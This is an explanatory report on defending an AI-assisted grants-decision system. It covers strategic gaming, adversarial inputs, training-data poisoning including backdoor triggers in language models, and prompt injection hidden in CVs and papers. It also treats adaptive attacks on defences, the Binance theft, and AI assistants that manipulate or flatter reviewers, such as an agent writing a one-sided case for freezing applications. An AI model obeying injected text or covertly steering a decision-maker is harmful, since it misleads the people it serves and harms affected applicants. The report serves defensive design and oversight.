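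However, honest applicants must now also spend to pass. Someone with a true score of 52 must spend 8 to get a result they already deserved. If true scores between 50 and 60 are evenly spread, people in that range spend 5 on average, half of what passing is worth. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) call what qualified people must spend the "social burden" and show that an institution that becomes more accurate by anticipating gaming also increases it.

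The burden can fall unevenly. Suppose one group has to pay 2 for each point, perhaps because its members cannot afford an adviser. They can buy only five points, so those with true scores between 50 and 55 fail despite being qualified. An applicant who refuses to game the system fails with any true score below 60.

Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide which households could get social benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp break in the distribution of scores appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold, around the time local officials received the formula. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials did much of the manipulation. The grants agency should therefore consider that anyone who enters data for applicants might manipulate it, as well as the applicants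 themselves.

The agency can look for a similar break in declared incomes just below its own limit. Such a break would be weaker evidence than the one in Colombia, because people who know they earn too much may not apply.

Keeping the rule secret slows gaming, but it makes it harder to give refused households a reason they can challenge. It also favours people with contacts inside the agency. It is usually better to use information that is hard to fake, such as tax records instead of a self-written budget. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested a related idea in Kenya. It estimated how hard each behaviour was to change and built those estimates into the rule. In the field experiment, this worked better than ordinary machine learning when people knew the rule.

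Another remedy is to phase the benefit in instead of granting all of it at a single cutoff. Suppose the benefit in the test example rises steadily from 0 at a score of 40 to 10 at a score of 60. Faking an extra point then brings 0.5 and costs 1, so nobody has a reason to do it. The drawback is that people who score between 40 and 50 get something they do not qualify for, while those between 50 and 60 get less than the full amount. An agency can do this only if the law allows partial grants.

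### Altered inputs that fool a classifier

An alteration that a person would barely notice can change a classifier's answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) give a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of a million pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.001. Random changes of 0.01 to every pixel mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. If every change instead pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10, a thousand times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but this explains why a system can handle blurred scans well and still be easy to fool.

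Criminals often use simple methods to fool AI systems. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes two people in China who fooled the face-recognition check on a local government's tax system. They supplied manipulated video of other people's faces in place of a live camera image, then issued false invoices through a shell company. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in 77 million dollars. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) argues that research has concentrated too much on mathematically optimised changes to inputs, when real attackers often succeed with simple tricks.

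The usual defence inside the model is adversarial training, which repeatedly looks for the small change that does most damage to each training example and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry and colleagues raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 46% on a standard set of small photographs, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95% to 87%. Later methods have improved on both figures. Other methods can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer, but these proofs don't cover larger changes, such as a different income on a forged payslip.

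The grants agency can defend itself better by controlling where the input comes from. It can get income figures directly from the tax authority, or accept only payslips with a digital signature that its software can verify. It should also give applicants reasons for a decision without revealing p. A ring that sees p move from 0.40 to 0.35 knows that its last change helped, whereas a refusal without p gives it much less information.

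### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also manipulate the data a system learns from. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein of Google describes spammers reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to skew the filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018.

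The grants agency could poison its own training data even if no attacker plans it. If it treats every unquestioned payment as proof of eligibility, each successful fraud enters the next training set as an honest application, and the model learns to approve similar ones. The agency should train only on cases it has investigated, even though this leaves it with far fewer records.

A low percentage of bad training data does not guarantee that a model is safe. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model respond to a hidden trigger. This number was enough for models with 600 million parameters and for models with 13 billion, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The trigger only made the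 models produce nonsense, which may be easier than teaching them to approve a particular kind of application.

One defence limits the influence of each record. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose the agency trains 25 models, and they vote 20 to 5 to refer an application to a reviewer. Each poisoned record affects only one model, so seven could change the vote to 13 to 12 at most, and the application would still be referred. Reversing the result would take at least eight. The guarantee is exact but limited, since a ring may be able to plant more than seven records. Each model also learns from only a twenty-fifth of the data, so it is likely to be less accurate than a model trained on all of it.

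The agency should also record the source of every training case, limit how many can come from one adviser or office, and test each retrained model on a fixed set of investigated applications before using it. That test can reveal a general decline in performance, but it will probably miss a hidden trigger because none of the test applications contain it.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is text placed in material that a language model reads so that the model will follow it as an instruction. A model processing an application receives the agency's instructions and the applicant's letter as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside a document or web page that the system was asked to process. Conti and colleagues consider this form especially dangerous.

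Many job applicants have tried to manipulate the software that screens their CVs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which software extracts information from CVs, scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist from which a human recruiter chooses. Text that the software reads but a person does not notice can therefore raise one candidate's score and push another off the shortlist, and the recruiter may never see the second candidate's CV. Evan Gorelick reported in the *New York Times* article *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It.* (2025) that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. These figures cover only the attempts the company caught, so they don't show how often hidden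 text works.

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported, in *"Positive review only"*, finding 17 research papers from 14 institutions that contained hidden instructions to AI tools to review them favourably. Keuper (2025) tested such instructions in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* and found that simple ones could raise the acceptance rate to 100%. However, many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without any manipulation, so the instructions often could not raise the rate much.

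In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used this method on reviewers by hiding instructions in the submitted papers that would make a language model put particular phrases into its review. The phrases exposed reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to, and the organisers rejected almost 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted to the conference. Hidden instructions therefore work on at least some of the tools people use every day.

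### Filters, training and architecture

A filter examines incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Its weakness is repetition. If it stops a share s of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is 1 − sⁿ:

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of success in 3 tries | In 50 tries | In 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 92% | Almost 100% |
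| 99% | 3% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 5% | 39% |

A filter that stops 95% of attempts is therefore a reasonable obstacle for a household that can apply three times a month, but not for a ring. A stricter filter also stops more honest people. If it wrongly flags 1% of applications, it creates up to 100 extra reviews a month, at a cost of up to 2,000 euros. Filters can disrupt legitimate use much more when they protect agents. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 office-type tasks and 629 attack tests, found that a detector reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against a GPT-4o agent from about half to 8%. With the detector, however, the agent completed only 41% of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 69% without it.

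Developers can instead train the model to ignore instructions in documents. In *SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed a model pairs of answers, one that followed an injected instruction and one that kept to the original task, and trained it to prefer the second. Success rates for a range of attacks fell below 10%. This training has little effect on ordinary use and is worth doing. But it only makes the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, so repeated attempts can still succeed.

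Architectural defences limit the harm a manipulated input can cause even if it fools the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system with two models and an ordinary program between them. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as computer code. The other reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. The program runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against security rules. A sentence in an email can't add a step to the plan because the model that writes the plan never reads the email.

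On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone must also write and maintain the security rules. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents lost more performance, keeping at most 57% of that of leading models, because the planner must foresee what will appear on the screen. An attacker could also steer the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan by changing what it saw.

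That remaining weakness is serious for decision systems. CaMeL protects the sequence of actions, but a grants decision depends on what the documents contain. A letter that cannot directly trigger a payment might still cause the reading model to report a false income, which every later step would then use even if it worked correctly.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes six arrangements that restrict a model after it has read untrusted text. One, which the work calls map-reduce, processes each document separately so that one cannot influence how the system handles another. The grants agency could combine this with strict limits on what the reading model returns:

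1. A model with no tools reads one document at a time. It can return only fixed fields, such as income, household size and date.
2. Ordinary code rejects impossible values and compares the income with tax records.
3. A separate scoring model calculates p from the checked fields and never sees the applicant's text.

An injection can then only put a false value in a field, which an applicant could also do by lying on the form. The tax comparison works against both injected values and lies. Some genuine circumstances, such as a partner who moved out last week, do not fit into fixed fields. If 500 applications a month are like this, sending them to reviewers costs 10,000 euros and adds 25 files a day. This seems justified for decisions about money, although an agency that only sorts incoming letters by topic could probably manage with a filter.

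### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. A real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works, so a good result on old attacks can be badly misleading.

Defences against manipulated inputs often fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues designed such attacks for 13 published defences for image classifiers and got around all of them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They tested 12 defences, including filters and specially trained models, against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90%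 of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers in a contest with over 500 participants defeated every defence they faced.

Newer models are harder to attack, but none is immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attack counted only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final response. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. The concealment is as worrying for the grants agency as the success rate, because reading the agent's final response would not reveal the attack.

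Repeated attacks on an AI system are not really independent of one another, so it is better to measure their success rate than to calculate it from the rate for a single attempt. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports such a measurement, using attacks from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with up to ten and 63% with up to 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been 38% and 99%. Apparently, nearly all attacks failed on some tasks, while attacks on others succeeded quickly, so a list of the weak tasks is more useful than the average. Models released since then may do better.

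An agency that commissions a test of its system against manipulated inputs should give the testers the design documents, a working copy and as many attempts as a fraud ring could make. The report should show the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10, 50 and 500 attempts, and count false field values as well as false approvals. If 300 attempts with one type of attack all fail, the success rate for that type is probably below 1%. This result does not cover new types of attack, so the agency should repeat the test when it changes the model or the defences and when new attacks become known.

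### The Binance theft

Attackers may also reach a decision system through other software in the same organisation. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about 6.34 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, Binance's incident report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the methods they used.

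The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets installed a tampered developer tool. The security team noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews, gave the engineer a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of two more engineers' computers. One of these computers held a token that let anyone who had it deploy software on Binance's systems.

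Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. A human could not have vetoed the transfers in time, because the attackers emptied five wallets of 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

People disagree about how much AI mattered in the attack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. He said the poisoned software, fake recruiter, reused credentials and excessive deployment rights were all familiar, and "none of it required a model". Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so it has a commercial interest in how people understand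 the attack.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on AI, telling Yahoo Finance that it makes hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts also believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This is compatible with Segal's account, since attackers may use AI for steps that do not require it.

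Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, said the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's AI push and would tighten them again, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reported that she thought these broad permissions may have contributed to the theft, but that investigators had not yet established the final technical cause. Binance has hired three security firms to review its procedures, according to Bulusu's *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (2026).

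He Yi's explanation is plausible, and if it is correct, the AI rollout mattered more than the tool itself. The published accounts do not explain what the attackers did with the tool, so the theft is not a confirmed case of prompt injection. The attackers may have injected instructions, stolen the tool's credentials or used it as the engineer could, and each calls for a different defence. They had also controlled a company computer for weeks, so they might have reached the other two engineers without the tool. Narrower deployment rights would probably have helped even if the attackers did not need the tool.

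A limit on payments might not have been enough, because the attackers used the signing service to give a program they controlled partial rights over at least one Ethereum wallet. A cap that counted only transfers made through the service might not have covered what that program did next. The grants agency has a similar gap if its software limits payments but lets the same account change the list of people who may approve them.

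The agency's threat model should therefore include its own office assistants and list the files, computers and passwords that each can reach. An assistant that drafts letters does not need access to the payment system. Staff also need to be able to report mistakes safely. Segal notes that an employee who ran malware during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would reveal the job search. Segal advises companies to promise in advance not to punish such reports. After the theft, Binance tested staff with simulated phishing and other deception. According to InternetUA, the seven people who failed each received a serious warning and were told they could lose their jobs if they failed again. The warnings may make staff more careful, but they could also discourage someone who runs a malicious file from reporting it.

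## Keeping the system from manipulating the person who decides

An attacker can change a decision by fooling the system, but the system can also change it without an attacker, by misleading the person who decides.

Suppose the grants agency gives its reviewers a language-model assistant that reads a referred application, answers questions about it and recommends a decision on request, and the assistant persuades a reviewer to refuse. This was honest persuasion if the assistant pointed to a payslip showing too high an income, because the reviewer could weigh that evidence. It was plain error if the assistant misread the payslip, and manipulation if it left out a letter in the applicant's favour because its instructions reward refusals. A more capable model would misread fewer payslips, but it might also write more convincing one-sided summaries.

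### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main accounts, which would count different things in a grants office:

| Account | Manipulation is | What it would count | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Influence that does not engage deliberation | A preselected "refuse" button that a tired reviewer clicks by habit | A misleading summary that the reviewer thinks about carefully |
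| Hidden influence | Influence the person is unaware of and could not easily notice | A summary that omits a helpful letter | Open nagging |
| Trickery | Getting someone to break the norms of sound belief, desire or emotion | Wording that makes a trivial mismatch look suspicious | Software with no identifiable intention |
| Pressure | Pushing someone without forcing them | "Are you sure?" after every approval | A default that nobody notices |

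*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes AI manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if influencing people raises the system's reward in training. Intent is harder to establish because it requires evidence that the system in some sense plans for that influence, and such plans are hard to detect in a language model.

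The agency can use a working definition that avoids the question of intent. Advice is manipulative if something other than the facts of the case shaped it, such as a sales target or the reviewer's own opinion, and the reviewer would discount the advice if they knew. The omitted letter meets this definition, but a misread payslip does not. The definition does not cover open pressure such as repeated prompts, so the agency should ban those separately.

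### Agreeing with the reviewer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user already thinks. Training can encourage it because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a true one. In a grants office, sycophancy does the most damage when a reviewer's first impression is wrong and the assistant should correct it.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured how sycophancy affects choices. About 1,500 people each worked through ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or estimating a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their decision. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

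The chatbot conversations moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had expected them to move further apart. Answers to questions with a correct solution also became more accurate. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic reduced the convergence but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. People who seldom used AI converged less, and *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that sycophantic assistants mislead novices in problem-solving tasks. New reviewers may therefore need more protection.

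The experiment compared an assistant that adapts to the reviewer's opinion with no assistant. An agency that has already decided to use an assistant needs a comparison with one that does not adapt, which the experiment did not include.

### Selection, framing and other people's interests

A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose an agent asks permission to freeze 40 linked applications and itself writes the case for the freeze. It reports that all 40 share an address but leaves out that the address is a hostel, so the approver sees only the evidence that favours the freeze.

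Framing can influence a decision even when no facts are hidden. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Designers have to present the number somehow, but this does not excuse choosing the wording that gets the result they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a passenger on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people and uses the opportunity to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The agency can print both versions, as in "30% likely to be ineligible, 70% likely to be eligible", and leave both buttons unselected.

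The interests of whoever configured the system can drive all of these. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book, with a random fifth of the catalogue secretly sponsored:

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
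| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone had little effect, and the labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Most people who had kept the book still wanted it, perhaps because the choice of a novel matters little.

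*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between options, some of them harmful, with help from an AI assistant. An assistant with a hidden aim moved people towards a harmful option in 42% of cases involving personal problems, compared with 13% for a neutral assistant. For purchases, the figures were about 60% and roughly a third. Giving the assistant with the hidden aim a set of established psychological tactics made no clear difference. The study had only 233 participants and the situations were hypothetical, but it suggests that a supplier doesn't need expertise in manipulation to cause harm.

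*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found something similar with more people. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the US and India considered a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, and others read one-sided information cards. When the model was also told to use tactics such as appeals to fear, 30.3% of its responses on policy contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. Yet the version that used more tactics often changed no more minds than the other, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. A filter that counts manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor measure of influence, and a good result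 in one field is weak evidence about another.

### How far experiments on opinion apply to casework

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled people. Participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, participants could donate to charity from a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

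The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

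Covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use had far less effect than open persuasion in one experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero on that measure, although a finer scale showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

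One reason is that the subject seldom came up, so 40% of the group never encountered the argument. But even those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

A reviewer's situation is closer to the open conversation, because the assistant's advice is about the case on the screen. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. That fading does little to protect against a wrong refusal, because the reviewer has to agree for only a few seconds for the refusal to go through.

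Other differences may favour the reviewer, who has a file to check, a professional duty and practice with similar cases. Participants who knew more about the issue were only modestly better protected, with the AI leading human persuaders by 5.4 points among them and 7.0 points among those who knew less. But knowing about an issue is not the same as professional training. The larger problem is that political opinions have no agreed correct answer. A shift of 21 points could be an improvement or a mistake, so we cannot use these experiments to predict how many wrong refusals an assistant would cause.

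### Defences

The first step is to remove the incentive to manipulate. The agency's contract should forbid any fee, target or training reward based on refusals, sales or time spent with the assistant. It should also forbid training on how often reviewers accept the advice, because a model trained to raise that rate learns whatever makes reviewers agree, whether or not the advice is good. Confirmed outcomes from investigated cases are a safer training target. The book experiment suggests that disclosing a commercial interest is a weak substitute for removing it.

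The screen for referred cases already shows the application before any recommendation. Each fact the assistant cites should come with the exact passage and its source. Kasneci and Kasneci also advise showing conflicting sources instead of silently reconciling them, marking inference separately from evidence, and having the person write the justification in their own words. They did not test these recommendations.

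The assistant should then present the best case for the alternative. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable towards it or balanced. The favourable chatbot left opinions 0.17 standard deviations more positive, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments, although this was only a correlation. Forced balance could make a clear case look doubtful, so the assistant must be able to report that it found no arguments for the alternative.

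Reviewers also need information that does not pass through the assistant, such as the original documents, the tax record or a call to the applicant. They need it because people are poor at telling which claims are false, and a second summary from the same model can omit the same letter as the first.

Limiting a summary to about 50 words and three sourced facts would remove much of the advantage that comes from volume. It might also remove useful information, and a short summary can still be unfair.

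### Swapping the reviewer's opinion

The working definition suggests a direct test, which is to change something that should not matter and see whether the advice changes. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote two opening messages for each of 30 tasks, one for each way the user might lean. Their chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it suited the user's leaning. They sent the same 60 messages to 102 other models and found similar sycophancy on average, with no upward trend over time.

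For its own test, the agency takes 200 referred applications that it has fully investigated, 63 of them ineligible. It gives the assistant each file three times, in separate sessions, and changes only the reviewer's opinion. The results might look like this:

| Reviewer's message | Refusals recommended, 63 ineligible | Refusals recommended, 137 eligible | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 55 | 12 | 180 (90%) |
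| "I think we should refuse" | 61 | 31 | 167 (84%) |
| "I think we should approve" | 42 | 4 | 175 (88%) |

Changing the reviewer's opinion moves the share of recommended refusals from 23% to 46%, while overall accuracy changes much less. The more important figure is the assistant's accuracy when the reviewer is wrong, which is 74% (148 of 200), compared with 90% when the assistant is given no opinion. It still recommends approval for 106 of the 137 eligible applicants whom the reviewer wants to refuse, and refusal for 42 of the 63 ineligible applicants whom the reviewer wants to approve.

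Suppose reviewers' first opinions are wrong in 10% of the month's 1,800 referred cases, and they correct themselves whenever the assistant disagrees. The assistant's sycophancy then causes about 17 extra wrong refusals and 12 extra wrong payments a month, which together cost about 46,000 euros. If reviewers often ignore the assistant, the cost is lower, but the assistant is also less useful.

It can be rational for the assistant to move towards the user's view. *BASIL* (2025) warns that a changed prompt may contain valid evidence. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the bare opinion "refuse" multiplies the odds of ineligibility by nine, which should raise p from 0.3 to 0.79. But the reviewer already holds that opinion. If the assistant adds it to its advice, the reviewer counts it twice, mistaking it for an independent view. For this job, a bare opinion should therefore not change the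 assistant's advice.

The agency should also add a real document to some files, such as proof that a partner has moved out, and check that the new facts change the recommendation. Otherwise, an assistant that ignored everything reviewers told it would pass the test.

A few variations make the test more realistic:

- Repeat the version with no opinion, to see how much the advice varies by chance.
- Add a claim of authority, such as "as a senior reviewer". *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compares stated opinions with and without claimed expertise.
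- Run the test inside long working sessions, because *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025).
- Separate the files on which the assistant was unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) relates conformity to the model's own uncertainty.

The simplest fix is to have the software save the assistant's assessment before the reviewer types anything, so that the reviewer's opinion can't influence it. The reviewer's later questions can still reveal that opinion to the assistant, so the first assessment should stay on the screen. The agency can test for the effects of framing and hidden interests in the same way, by changing which button is preselected or changing the supplier's instructions.

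### The EU's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI practices. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. It has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.
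3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm results or is likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on manipulative techniques can apply even when nobody intends to manipulate. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines allow for "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as influence that is transparent and respects individual autonomy.

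The ban could cover an assistant that misleads a reviewer into refusing a household, because the person harmed need not be the person misled. A supplier's hidden instruction to favour refusals might meet all four conditions, if losing an emergency grant counts as significant harm. An assistant that agrees too readily with reviewers would probably not meet the first condition, even if this cost 46,000 euros a month. The agency therefore needs a stricter limit in its contract, such as a cap on how much the recommendations change when the agency swaps the reviewer's opinion.

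## Building ways to override, stop and appeal

A reviewer who notices that the assistant left out a helpful letter can correct that one case. If the assistant has been leaving out letters for a month, somebody also has to stop it, find the households it has harmed and pay them. The agency has to assign each of these jobs to someone before anything goes wrong.

### Five paths

| Path | Who holds it | Trigger | Time limit | Fallback | Record |
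|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one recommendation | The reviewer on the case | The file contradicts the recommendation | Before the decision goes out | The reviewer's own decision | The fact that settled it |
| Pause one class of decisions | The duty manager, at any reviewer's request | Three similar errors in a week, or outdated rules | One hour after the report | Reviewers take that class | Which cases are waiting, and the condition for ending the pause |
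| Stop the whole system | Either of two duty officers, acting alone | Errors across classes, or a suspected break-in | Ten minutes | Pay people already on the benefits register, review the rest | The time, the pending payments, a copy of the system's state |
| Reverse past decisions | The head of grants | A confirmed fault | Five working days to list the cases, ten to correct them | Households keep disputed money meanwhile | Each case, its correction and the letter sent |
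| Appeal | The applicant, before someone new to the case and then a tribunal | Any refusal or demand for repayment | Three months to appeal, ten working days for the agency's answer | No recovery of money during the appeal | The outcome and the cause of any error |

The exact numbers matter less than having a name and a limit in every row.

A pause for one class works only if the software can separate that class from the rest. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The grants software likewise needs a separate switch for each region, language and document type. Without them, a pause to fix errors in reading one kind of payslip would delay emergency money for every applicant.

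Someone must also have the job of using the switch. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, with his clothing caught in the steps. For more than 20 minutes, people walked past a marked stop button. He died ten days later. Everyone there had the authority to stop the escalator, but nobody had a duty to do so until a transit employee arrived. The table therefore relies on duty officers rather than "any member of staff".

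Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, the authority to order one was mostly what was missing in economic and societal harms, while the technical means were mostly missing in physical harms and cases involving agents. The 80% may be too high, because an incident that someone stopped early is less likely to appear in a collection of harms. But the difference between types of harm suggests that a grants agency should focus first on who has the authority to order a stop.

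### Whether the person can really intervene

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions that a person overseeing a system must meet. The agency can turn each into a check.

The person overseeing the system needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A duty officer should therefore stop the live system twice a year, during a quiet hour, while a colleague measures how long payments continue to go out. The agency should also compare 50 overrides with the letters that households received, to check whether a later step in the software restored the original recommendation.

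Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and choose an action that reduces it. The agency can test this by giving reviewers 20 old files and asking them what the system relied on and what would happen after an override. If a reviewer can't find the payslip behind an income figure within two minutes, the screen needs improving.

Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, and exhaustion or dull work can take that ability away. If files arrive in random order, reviewers' override rate should be about the same in the first and last hours of a shift. A steep drop in overrides by the last hour suggests that reviewers have stopped reading the files.

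An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness, and so has a reason to neglect the second task. In the grants office, it matters who writes the reviewers' appraisals, and a manager whose own target is an empty queue is a poor choice for that job.

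On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An agency that gives a reviewer four minutes a file and hides the payslips therefore cannot fairly blame the reviewer for a wrong refusal. The conditions come from argument, not experiment. An office could pass every check and still miss many errors, so measuring how often reviewers catch them needs a separate test.

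### Interventions that let the system resume

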